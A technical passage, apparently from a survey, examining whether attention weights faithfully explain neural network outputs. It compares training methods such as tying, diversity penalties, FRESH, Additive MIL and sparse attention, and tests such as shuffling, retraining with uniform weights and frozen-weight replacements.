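The drops in F1 probably exaggerate the effect. F1 is zero when a network never assigns the positive label, even if it gets every negative example right. With tying and dot-product scoring, uniform weights reduced the F1 on the anemia records from 91.0 to zero. These records are about 1,900 words long, and a plain average may dilute the evidence so much that the classifier's constant term determines every prediction.

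Deeper encoders made the ordinary networks less dependent on their attention weights. With three recurrent layers, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary SST network's score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the tied one. On IMDb, the effect of tying was weaker with three layers, at 21.3 points instead of 43.3. Tutek and Šnajder treat these results as preliminary and call their methods "by no means foolproof". The penalty pushes each vector towards w_i without forcing the two to be equal, so a vector close to w_i can still carry a little context that the classifier magnifies.

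### Pushing the vectors apart

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues addressed the same mixing by making the vectors at different positions less similar. They measured this similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors. Conicity is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they point in many different directions. In ordinary recurrent classifiers, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77.

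Their diversity network adds conicity to the loss as a penalty. Their orthogonal network subtracts from each new hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with conicity in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Diversity | Orthogonal | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 (0.68) | 79.95 (0.20) | 80.05 (0.28) | 80.05 |
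| IMDb | 89.49 (0.69) | 88.54 (0.08) | 88.71 (0.18) | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 95.60 (0.53) | 95.40 (0.06) | 96.00 (0.18) | 92.85 |
| Amazon | 93.73 (0.50) | 92.90 (0.05) | 93.04 (0.16) | 87.88 |
| Anemia | 88.54 (0.46) | 90.09 (0.09) | 90.17 (0.12) | 88.27 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 (0.61) | 91.99 (0.08) | 87.05 (0.12) | 85.39 |

The last column is for a network without context, which processes each word on its own. On SST and IMDb it was about as accurate as the two new designs, so anyone who wants a readable map there could drop the recurrent encoder. The new designs are more useful on the Amazon reviews, where the network without context lost almost six points and the diversity network lost less than one. That advantage has to come from context, so the diversity network's vectors must still contain information about other words.

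Low conicity also doesn't guarantee that the weights matter. For example, the four vectors (1, 5, 0), (1, −5, 0), (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) have a mean of (1, 0, 0) and a conicity of 0.20, the same as the diversity network's on SST. But if a classifier uses only the first number, every position has a reading of 1, so no set of weights can change the score. Shuffling the weights is a better test, and Mohankumar and colleagues report that their networks are sensitive to it.

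Suppose an encoder stores each word in the vector of the next position. Conicity wouldn't detect the shift, because the vectors would be as varied as the words. Shuffling wouldn't detect it either, because the weights would still affect the output. Yet every highlight would be one word off, an error that tying penalises directly.

Mohankumar and colleagues found that the ordinary network gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation on Yelp, where punctuation makes up 11.0% of the text, while the new networks mostly ignored it. Judges preferred the diversity network's maps for 72.3% of the Yelp samples, 62.2% of the SNLI samples and 99.0% of the bAbI samples. But the judges were assessing plausibility, and a penalty that made the maps tidier without changing how the network reached its output could have led to the same preferences.

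Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and gave each word in the vocabulary a number s of its own, which doesn't depend on context:

z = a_1 s_1 v_1 + … + a_n s_n v_n

Accuracy stayed about the same across five kinds of encoder. To test the explanations, they deleted the most important word of each text and measured the share of texts whose predicted label changed. The simplest version of their method raised this share from 11.7% to 14.0% when they chose the word by attention weight multiplied by its gradient, but lowered it from 8.4% to 7.3% when they chose the word by attention weight alone.

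With a linear classifier, position i now contributes a_i s_i r_i to the score, so the attention weight is one of three factors instead of one of two. The gradient with respect to a_i is s_i r_i, which includes the new factor. The method therefore improved explanations that combine attention with gradients but made ordinary attention maps slightly less informative.

### Training a new classifier on the selected text

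FRESH, the select-then-predict model that showed fewer signs of a code in Jacovi and Goldberg's tests, doesn't try to stop mixing. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, built it from separately trained parts:

1. A first classifier learns the task from the full texts. Its attention weights or gradients provide an importance score for each word.
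2. A simple rule keeps the words with the highest scores, or the unbroken passage with the highest total. Depending on the dataset, this leaves 10% to 30% of the text. Optionally, another network learns to imitate the rule.
3. A new classifier learns the task from the selected words alone, and only this classifier makes the final prediction.

The new classifier receives only the words that the rule keeps, so mixing them together cannot reintroduce the dropped words. Two reviews that yield the same selection must get the same prediction, however complicated the new classifier is, and even if the scores in step 1 were a poor guide to what the first classifier used. An ordinary attention map over a recurrent encoder offers no comparable guarantee.

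This design doesn't explain why those words were selected, because the first classifier read the whole text. Jain and colleagues motivate their work partly by the need to know whether a model uses sensitive features such as gender. Suppose a system screens job references, and one of them reads "She led the team well but missed two deadlines". If the first classifier has learned to give high scores to criticism of women and praise of men, the new classifier receives "missed two deadlines" from her reference and "led the team well" from an otherwise identical reference for a man. Gender then determines the outcome, even though the new classifier never sees a pronoun.

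Training the parts separately also doesn't rule out a code completely. Training doesn't push the first classifier to send signals, because the new classifier's errors don't affect it. But if the first classifier's attention happened to fall on commas in positive reviews and on full stops in negative ones, the new classifier would learn to use the difference to predict the label. Restricting what the selecting part can read could limit this, much as the Atari networks of Mott and colleagues compute their queries only from the previous state.

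Jain and colleagues report that FRESH predicts better than select-then-predict models whose parts are trained together, and is easier to train. But its new classifier receives only a small part of the text. An SST sentence has 17 words on average, so a 20% limit leaves three or four. Each word is either kept or dropped, so the selection doesn't show which of the kept words mattered most to the new classifier.

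### Scoring the parts before adding them up

When a nonlinear classifier follows the weighted sum, even a part with a small weight can have a large effect. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) describes this problem in networks that diagnose disease from large tissue slides. Additive MIL, which Javed and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids it by reversing the order of the last two steps. If g is the classifier, the usual design and the additive one are

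usual: score = g(a_1 v_1 + … + a_n v_n)

additive: score = g(a_1 v_1) + … + g(a_n v_n)

In the additive design, patch i contributes c_i = g(a_i v_i) to the score. The score is the sum of these contributions, so deleting one while keeping the other weights fixed changes the score by exactly that amount, for any g.

The score in the usual design can't be broken down by patch in this way. Suppose g returns its input, capped at 1, and three patches have weighted values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.8, so the usual score is 1. Deleting the first patch lowers the score by 0.1, and deleting either of the others changes nothing. These effects add up to only 0.1 of the score of 1. In the additive design, the score is 1.8, and the patches contribute 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

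One should then display the contributions, not the weights. A contribution can be negative, which a weight can't, and it need not be proportional to the weight, because g can amplify a small weighted value, as in the Waymo example. According to *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), inherently interpretable networks in this field make the prediction depend linearly on the attention scores. Applying the weight last does this:

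score = a_1 g(v_1) + … + a_n g(v_n)

This is network A with a more powerful way of computing the readings.

The contributions are exact only for fixed weights. Removing a patch from the slide also redistributes its weight to the other patches, so the score can rise even if the patch's contribution was positive. The weights can also still leak information about other parts of the input into the score. In the earlier review with the punctuation code, the comma contributes 0.96 to a score of 0.95, which is arithmetically correct but doesn't show the role of the word "loved".

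The additive design also can't represent a diagnosis that depends on two patches together, unless the encoder combines them beforehand, which brings mixing back. Even a perfect breakdown by region shows a pathologist where the evidence is but not what it consists of, so *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* considers Additive MIL of limited use to its end users. SI-MIL describes tissue by measurable properties of cell nuclei, but it inherits the errors of the program that identifies the nuclei. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* tries to learn such concepts automatically.

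### Do sparse weights help?

Unlike softmax, sparse attention sets many weights to exactly zero, so no later layer can amplify what those positions contribute. This brought a clear improvement in Pandey and Vashisht's photograph mosaics, where the network scored each segment separately. Text is a harder test when the encoder mixes information across positions.

Patel, Konam and Selvaraj (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Medication Regimen Extraction from Medical Conversations*, used attention to find the words a doctor uses to say how often to take a medicine, how to take it and whether to change it. They had about 45,000 training examples labeled with categories such as "twice a week", but only 150 with the relevant words marked. So they trained a classifier in which the text can affect the predicted label only through an attention-weighted sum, and took the words that attention highlighted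 as the answer.

One of their ways of turning scores into weights, Fusedmax, chooses the weights that maximise

a_1 e_1 + … + a_n e_n − γ × (½ × sum of the squared weights + sum of the differences between neighbouring weights)

where each difference counts as positive and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared weights are what allow exact zeros here, and the second penalty makes neighbouring words share the same weight, so the result is usually an unbroken phrase. The scores below, out of 100, are for networks that received the 150 marked examples and used the paper's new transformer-based scoring function.

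| Weights | Overlap with the marked words | Overlap of the longest shared phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.7 | 48.1 |
| Fusedmax | 47.3 | 49.6 |
| Softmax first, Fusedmax for the last rounds of training | 51.7 | 55.4 |

Sparsity made the highlighted phrases more coherent, but a network that used Fusedmax from the start more often chose the wrong part of the conversation. A plausible reason is that a word with zero weight adds nothing to the sum, so training provides little signal that the word would have been useful.

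The bottleneck lowered average F1 from 58.5 for ordinary BERT classifiers to 47.3 when the network was trained on categories alone, and to 53.3 when it also received the marked words. But Patel and colleagues also froze the bottleneck network's encoder, because otherwise training spread each word's information to its neighbours and spoiled the extraction. Some of the drop may therefore come from preventing further mixing. Their scoring function also takes the entire conversation as input, so in principle it could infer the category and encode it in which words it selects.

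Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparse weights identify the influential words in three text classification tasks. They found only a weak relationship between each word and the vector at its position, with or without sparsity. They also found no other plausible way to get from sparse weights to a small set of influential words. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), sparse weights agreed less with other measures of importance than ordinary weights did.

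This makes sense because a zero weight removes only the vector at that word's position, and "waste" may still decide the output through the vector at "was". A reader is also more likely to draw the wrong conclusion from a sparse map than from a diffuse one, since a single highlighted word looks like a clear reason.

### Sparse attention throughout a language model

In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so making every attention layer sparse limits that movement. Sparse attention weights on top of a recurrent encoder can't do this, because the encoder has already mixed information across positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) took trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters and continued training them to use as few connections as possible without increasing their original prediction loss. About 0.4% of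 the attention connections were enough. If this share applied evenly, a head reading 1,000 tokens would keep about 2,000 of its roughly 500,000 possible connections, or two per token.

Such a model still mixes information between tokens, but the mixing can be traced. Suppose the model is completing "France has its capital in". An early layer might copy information from "France" to "its", and a later one from "its" to "in". The later map alone would highlight "its". One can follow the information back to "France" when each token has only two connections, but hundreds of small weights per token create far too many routes to check. For particular tasks, the researchers found that the relevant heads and MLPs had up to 100 times fewer connections among them than in the original model.

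This is more encouraging than the results for text classifiers, and the models are much larger. But a list of connections doesn't show what information passed along them or what the MLPs did with it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as a limitation. Fine-tuning produces a new network that may work differently from the original, even if it predicts as well, so its attention maps explain the sparse model and are only suggestive about the original.

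### Penalising a map that fails a test

Training can also target the explanation directly. *IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) uses learned coefficients to combine the queries and keys of all heads and layers into a single map, and trains that map to pass tests of faithfulness. One part of the loss favours maps whose highest-scoring words lower the model's confidence when removed, and another favours maps whose highest-scoring words are enough for the answer on their own.

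On IMDb, removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.323 with softmax and 0.273 with a sparse alternative, compared with 0.115 for a plain average of all the attention maps. When only the highlighted words remained, confidence fell least with the sparse version, by 0.040, compared with 0.132 for softmax and 0.157 for the plain average. Sparse maps were therefore better at finding a few sufficient words, while softmax maps were better at covering all the words that mattered. However, the error ranges were wide in the first test, and both tests are almost the same as the training objectives, so a different kind of test would provide stronger evidence.

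### Training the map to fall on the right object

In *CAMAL* (2026), Hundal, Dong and colleagues used outlines of the object in each training picture to correct where an image network "attends". They add a term to the usual loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × (average heat outside the outline − average heat inside it)

The heat comes from Grad-CAM, not from an attention layer. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the class score responds to each of the network's feature maps and adds the maps up in proportion. The method therefore also works on networks without an attention layer. If a network does have one, its attention weights could fall somewhere else even when the heat satisfies the penalty.

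Across six networks and three sets of pictures, the heat maps matched the outlines much better than those of networks trained with rougher reference regions. For a vision transformer on photographs of cats and dogs, the overlap was 80.2 out of 100, compared with 3.2. The second figure is surprisingly low, because if an animal fills 40% of the picture, even a map covering a random half of it would have an overlap of about 29. The comparison maps must have been nearly empty or mostly outside the animals, so they are a weak standard.

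Hundal and colleagues also removed pixels from the images, starting with the hottest on the heat map. Confidence fell faster than in the comparison networks, with a 39% smaller area under the curve. They take this as evidence of faithfulness, but removing the animal from a photograph would lower the confidence of almost any competent classifier. An outline drawn by a person would probably pass this test too, even though it contains no information about the network. A useful control would be to use the outlines to remove pixels from the images given to an ordinary network, and see how much of the difference remains.

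Mean accuracy was higher with attention supervision than with ordinary training in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. In four environments based on the game Doom, the maps improved but the gain in score wasn't significant. The heat map in these environments comes from the network's estimate of future reward, not from its choice of action, so even a perfectly faithful map wouldn't explain an action.

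### Is there "no gap between explanation and mechanism"?

Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, makes a much bolder claim for a penalty on attention. His method divides a text into blocks of related words and penalises attention between blocks:

loss = prediction loss + sum over layers of λ(layer) × (attention weights between blocks, each multiplied by the distance between the blocks)

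In the recommended version, λ grows with the fifth power of depth, so the penalty is negligible in the early layers and strong in the last few. Diederich argues that attention to a block then contributes directly to the prediction, so "there is no gap between explanation and mechanism". He tested this on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model, fine-tuned on a single book.

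| Penalty | Perplexity | Attention that follows the blocks | Spread of attention (entropy, bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 0.119 | 2.42 |
| Mostly in the last layers | 7.87 | 0.194 | 2.43 |
| Equal in all layers | 9.27 | 0.509 | 2.31 |

The recommended version raised perplexity by only 4%, but it also changed little. Less than a fifth of its attention followed the blocks, and its attention was no more concentrated than before. Diederich interprets this as useful flexibility. Yet he also writes that the penalty mathematically ensures block structure in the final layers and could help to prove that certain flows of information are impossible. A finite penalty discourages attention between blocks but does not rule it out, and most of that attention remained.

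The same problem appears in his worked example, a sentence about a neural network that finds something suspicious in a brain scan and sets off a safety alert. The share of attention that followed the blocks was 0.62 in the first layer, which had no penalty, and 0.31 in the last, where the penalty was strongest. He notes that the first layer's alignment was particular to this sentence. In the last layer, the final full stop gave 18.2% of its attention to its own block, "safety alert.", and 58.4% to "The neural network".

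Diederich concludes that the model bases its decision mainly on the subject of the sentence. An attention sink is a more likely explanation, because the block that receives the most attention contains the first token of the text, where GPT-2 models commonly put surplus attention. The value vectors there may contribute almost nothing. Measuring them or deleting the block would help distinguish the two explanations. None of Diederich's three measures (perplexity, the spread of attention and agreement with the blocks) tests whether the output depends on the highlighted words.

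Attention weights are part of the computation in GPT-2 with or without the penalty, and in network B. Interpreting them also requires knowing which vectors they multiply and what earlier layers did to those vectors. The early layers can still mix positions, so a vector inside a block in the last layer may describe the entire sentence. Diederich acknowledges that his measures "do not directly assess interpretability value" and calls for experts to evaluate the maps. Such studies would show whether people find the maps helpful, but testing his claim about the mechanism would require changing the attention and observing the output.

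## How can one check whether a trained network depends on its attention?

A network can pass or fail any single test of its attention for several different reasons. Five steps, in this order, help to narrow them down:

1. Trace every path from the input to the output, and note which parts of the input each attention score depends on.
2. Retrain the network with uniform weights.
3. Go back to the original network and change its attention weights, leaving everything else alone.
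4. If there is a bypass, silence it and see what attention can do by itself. Then silence attention instead.
5. Replace a part of the input that has little attention weight. Do this once while the network recomputes its weights and once with the weights frozen at their original values, and compare the results.

Tracing the paths through the network shows whether any of them bypass the attention layer. It also shows whether the score for one position can depend on the rest of the input, which would allow information to leak through the attention weights. It can't show whether the trained network uses either route.

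Retraining shows whether the task needs attention, but it does not show how the original network works. Retraining from several random starting points is worthwhile because accuracy varies by chance.

Changing the attention weights in the original network shows whether its output depends on them. It is better to measure the effect on the score than on the probability, because the probability may barely change when the prediction is confident. It also helps to record how much weight moved, because the effect may look small when the weights are nearly uniform. Even a clear effect doesn't show why the weights matter.

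### Reading the two results together

In the table, "cheap" means that the network loses little accuracy and "costly" that it loses a lot.

| Retraining with uniform weights | Changing the trained network's weights | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | cheap | Attention is dispensable and unused, so the map is a poor guide to the output. |
| cheap | costly | Attention is dispensable, but this network uses it, as on the IMDb film reviews. The map may be informative about this network. |
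| costly | cheap | Learned weights helped during training, but the finished network hardly uses them. The reasons for its output lie mostly in the encoder. |
| costly | costly | The network uses its weights, and networks of this design need them for the task. The map may be informative, but it may also be a code. |

The results are hardest to interpret when retraining with uniform attention weights lowers performance a lot, but changing the weights in the trained network lowers it only a little. This pattern fits Tutek and Šnajder's account of recurrent classifiers, but the retraining may also have gone badly, for instance because settings chosen for learned weights don't suit uniform ones.

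The classifier that signals its verdict through a comma or a full stop would probably perform almost as well if it were retrained with uniform attention weights, but much worse if its weights were changed without retraining. The retrained classifier could learn to assign +8 to "loved" and 0 to the other seven tokens of "I loved it, start to finish.", which average to 1. The original network depends heavily on its weights, so it passes the weight-change test even though its attention map highlights a comma.

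### Inputs that act only through the weights

Both tests can show a large drop in performance simply because uniform weights cut off one of the network's inputs. This happens when that input affects the output only through the attention weights, as the hypothesis did in the SNLI network. Two networks from 2026 also have such an input.

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) studies a detector of fake voice recordings. A pretrained speech encoder supplies one vector from each of 13 layers, and these vectors serve as both keys and values. The queries come from 152 handcrafted measurements of the recording, which describe properties such as vocal fold vibration and the frequency response of the recording equipment. The measurements can therefore influence the classifier only by changing how much weight each layer gets.

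*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) predicts the next value of measurements taken at irregular times, such as laboratory results in hospital records. Each value vector contains a variable's latest value or its recent slope. The time since the last measurement enters only the attention scores, so making the weights uniform would remove both the selection of variables and all direct information about elapsed time. A variant with every elapsed time set to zero roughly shows how much the timing alone helps. Its error was 6.6% higher on a set of intensive-care records and 69.4% higher on another with 393 variables.

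As with SNLI, one can add a second route from the affected input to the classifier and retrain the network. One can also test an already trained network by swapping that input between two examples. For instance, the detector could receive the measurements from a genuine recording and the speech vectors from a fake one. If such swaps rarely change the output, the measurements contribute little to it.

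### Silencing one path at a time

Won's detector also has a bypass, because the classifier receives the plain average of the 13 layer vectors as well as the attention-weighted sum. Won set the attention path's output to zero and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes at the same rate as it rejects genuine recordings.

Silencing attention lowered the detector's error on synthetic speech from 2.19% to 1.52%, but raised it from 2.00% to 2.76% on replayed recordings, where an attacker plays back a real person's voice. Won resampled the test recordings 2,000 times, and neither effect ever changed sign, though this doesn't show that another training run would give the same result. Silencing attention helped with ten of the 13 speech synthesis systems and slightly hurt with one. It helped most with the two whose speech the detector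 was worst at detecting.

Won attributes both effects to the handcrafted measurements. But a zero vector also removes the weighted mixture of speech vectors, which the measurements only helped to select. The rise for replayed recordings therefore shows that the detector uses its attention path, but doesn't show which part of that path it needs. Uniform weights would be more informative because they would keep the speech vectors and remove only the influence of the measurements.

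In Joshi and Hauskrecht's network the paths simply add up:

prediction = last observed value + correction from recent values + correction from recent slopes

Both corrections come from attention, while the last value bypasses it. In one example, a patient's last measured blood lactate was 16.96, and corrections of +4.13 and +0.24 brought the prediction to 21.33 (the true value was 22.42). About 80% of the prediction therefore bypassed attention. The attention map gave the most weight to bicarbonate, but this can only help to explain the correction.

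Setting the last value to zero would ruin every such prediction but prove little, because the network was trained to produce corrections that are added to it. If the outputs of the paths are added together, it is better to compare the sizes of their contributions. Otherwise, one can replace the bypass's output with its average over many inputs, which is less disruptive than setting it to zero.

This step can miss a path that matters when another path carries the same evidence. Silencing either one alone is then harmless, so both look unnecessary. One has to silence both at once to find out whether the network depends on them.

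### Replacing a word with the weights frozen

Suppose we replace "loved", which has very little weight in the comma example, with "saw", so that the review contains no opinion. If the network recomputes its weights, nothing in the review now favors the comma or the full stop, so it might give each of them 0.485, and the score would fall from 0.95 to 0. If we freeze the weights at their original values, the comma keeps its 0.96, and the score stays at 0.95 because the readings of "loved" and "saw" are both 0. "Loved" therefore affected the score only through the weights.

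With a linear classifier, the earlier formula for the effect of a word has an exact version for a whole replacement:

change in score = a_1 × (change in r_1) + … + a_n × (change in r_n)
+ (change in a_1) × new r_1 + … + (change in a_n) × new r_n

The run with frozen weights measures the first line, and the difference between the two runs measures the second. Replacing a word that has little weight can produce four patterns.

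| Effect with frozen weights | Effect with recomputed weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | The word didn't matter, or other words provide the same evidence. |
| large | large | The encoder had spread the word's information to other positions, or the information took a bypass. |
| none | large | The word acted by changing the weights. |
| large | none | The weights moved to another source of the same evidence. |

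Silencing the bypass beforehand helps to distinguish the two explanations in the second row.

Some difference between the runs is normal, because softmax weights have to sum to one. If we delete a word with a weight of 0.005, the other weights grow by about 0.5% even if each score depends only on its own word. The replacement may also receive some weight. A much larger shift among the other positions means the word influenced their scores.

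Such an influence isn't always a code, since the word "however" might reasonably direct attention to whatever follows it. But a reader of the attention map would still need to know about "however" to understand why the weight fell there.

Mott and colleagues removed small attention weights in the Atari networks, but this can't show whether the parts of the screen with small weights affect the output by helping to set the weights elsewhere. Those parts stay in the input, so they still influence the other weights. Jain and Wallace came closer in 2019 by computing gradients with the weights held fixed, and by deleting words and recomputing the weights. However, deleting a word is a much larger change than the tiny one a gradient measures.

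For Joshi and Hauskrecht's network, much of the answer can be worked out from the architecture without a test. The attention scores don't depend on the measured values, so changing a blood pressure reading gives the same result whether the attention weights are frozen or recomputed. The weights could still carry information about when measurements were taken and which are missing. Joshi and Hauskrecht note that an hour without a heart rate reading may indicate a faulty sensor or a deteriorating patient, so this information can matter a great deal.

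Replacing one word at a time misses evidence shared by several words, so one should also replace groups of words. In a network with many attention layers, one has to freeze the attention weights in all of them, or the replaced word can still affect the output by changing the weights that remain free.

### Does a larger weight mean a larger effect?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a faithful explanation by two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model:

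|observed change in the output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error one is willing to accept. The prediction has to come from the explanation alone, without running the changed model.

An attention map can't meet this condition by itself, because a weight doesn't specify how much the score would change. Take network A, which has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, readings of +2, 0 and −1, and a score of 1.3. Removing each position in turn and rescaling the other weights changes the score by −1.63, +0.33 and +0.26. Someone who knows the weights and the readings can predict all three changes exactly, but with only the weights they could at best guess which removal has the largest effect. Researchers who test attention maps therefore usually require only that positions with larger weights have larger effects.

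Won tested this by zeroing the vectors of one speech-encoder layer at a time in the attention path, while leaving the bypass intact. The table uses a rank correlation over the 13 layers to compare each layer's attention weight with the rise in the error rate when that layer was zeroed.

| Recordings | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | +0.62 | 0.03 |
| Synthetic speech | −0.28 | 0.35 |

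Won concludes that the map is faithful for replayed recordings but that there are no grounds for trusting it for synthetic speech. The map barely changed when Won resampled the recordings, with a correlation of 0.99 between resampled maps, so stability was no sign of faithfulness. With only 13 layers and two tests, p = 0.03 is suggestive evidence. Won also acknowledges that neighbouring layers hold similar information, so removing one layer may not reveal its importance.

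The result for synthetic speech has a further problem. The test measures whether removing a layer makes the detector worse, but the attention path as a whole was already making it worse. A layer with a large weight could have a strong, harmful influence, so that removing it would lower the error. The map would then score badly on the test even though it correctly showed what the detector used. Measuring how much the detector's scores changed in either direction would avoid this problem.

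Joshi and Hauskrecht changed the attention weights directly. On intensive-care records with 37 variables, they removed the three variables with the largest weights from each prediction and scaled up the rest. The mean squared error rose by 0.0417, about 18 times its normal value of 0.0023. Removing the three with the smallest weights lowered the error by only about 0.00001.

They take this as evidence that the weights are faithful. The first number is good evidence that the network uses its weights. It is stronger evidence here than it would be in a recurrent text classifier, because each value vector describes only one variable. The second number was nearly guaranteed, because removing variables with almost no weight can hardly change a weighted sum. Removing three random variables would have been a more useful comparison than removing the three least important ones.

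In networks with several attention layers, the result of a check can depend on how one combines the weights across layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by letting each node attend to its neighbours. They multiplied the weights along each route to a node, then added up the products for all routes that began with a given link. On one citation dataset, these sums correlated at 0.85 with the network's loss of confidence when the link was weakened, compared with 0.18 for a plain average of the weights over layers. In a newer version of the same kind of network, the correlations were only 0.10 and 0.01, so an attention map that passes this test in one architecture may fail it in a similar one.

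### States the network never met in training

Validity, the other condition of Madsen and colleagues, requires that training prepared the model for the states the test puts it in. They trained their language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so masking a token during a test gives it a kind of input it was trained on. An ordinary classifier of film reviews is not trained on reviews with words masked out. If its output changes when a word is removed, the cause may be the word's importance or the unfamiliar gap.

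The same goes for changes to attention weights. A linear classifier works well with unfamiliar weights, but further layers may not. Joshi and Hauskrecht's network rescales the result of its attention layer to a standard size before using it, so the correction doesn't necessarily shrink when the most useful variables are removed. This may be why removing three variables was so damaging. For blood oxygen saturation, the error rose about 130-fold, from 0.0015 to 0.1996. If the last observed value alone would have predicted better than that, the network was adding a badly wrong correction as well as missing information.

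Shin and colleagues tried to avoid unfamiliar states by setting a link's score to zero before the softmax, which always produces weights that sum to one. They didn't delete links from the graph, and they didn't set weights to zero after the softmax, because the weights would then no longer sum to one. But a link with a score of zero still gets some weight. With scores of 3, 1 and 0, setting the first score to zero lowers its weight from 0.84 to 0.21. With scores of −1, −2 and −2, the same change raises the weight from 0.58 to 0.79, the opposite of what they intended.

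Retraining with uniform weights avoids the problem, because the new network is trained only with those weights. For the remaining steps, one can choose replacements that resemble the training data, such as "saw" for "loved", or the weights the network computed for another review of the same length. Freezing the weights is also unnatural, because it combines the weights for one input with the vectors for another. One can check for this by also running the network with the new weights and the original vectors. If the two combinations lead to different conclusions, the effect can't be cleanly divided between weights and content.

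*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. Jia, Zhao and Li trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. For ViT, a vision transformer, they made heat maps by attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers and accounts for the residual connections. For the other three, they used Grad-CAM.

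They then removed pixels from each picture, hottest first, and averaged the network's confidence in its original answer over the whole process. A low average means the hottest pixels mattered most. On the wafers, they removed pixels either by setting them to zero, the background value, or by blurring them. They also ran the test on photographs of manufactured objects, setting pixels to zero and using networks pretrained on other photographs.

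| Network and heat map | Wafers, zeros | Wafers, blur | Photographs, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

Attention rollout was clearly the best method on wafers when the removed regions were replaced with zeros, but nearly the worst when they were blurred, and it was the worst on photographs. Jia and colleagues suggest that the network can still recognise a compact defect after blurring, which would penalise a map that picks out the defect precisely. They also concede that zeros in the middle of a wafer can create patterns unlike any in training. Neither replacement is clearly right, so they treat faithfulness as a property of the combination of network, explanation and kind of removal.

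The comparison with random removal is easier to interpret. On the wafers with zeros, removing pixels in random order gave scores of 0.480 for ViT, 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.508 for DenseNet121. Attention rollout was much better than chance, while the two Grad-CAM maps were close to chance.

They also tested RISE, which blacks out random parts of a picture 4,000 times and records how the network's confidence changes. On the wafers, it scored between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks, better than any other map. This is partly because RISE builds its map with the same kind of blacking out that the test uses. But on the photographs, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM for all three networks that used Grad-CAM.

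The photographs came with outlines of the real defects. ViT's attention maps overlapped most with these outlines, at 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps. An inspector who chose heat maps by their overlap with the defects would therefore have picked the ones that scored worst in the removal test.
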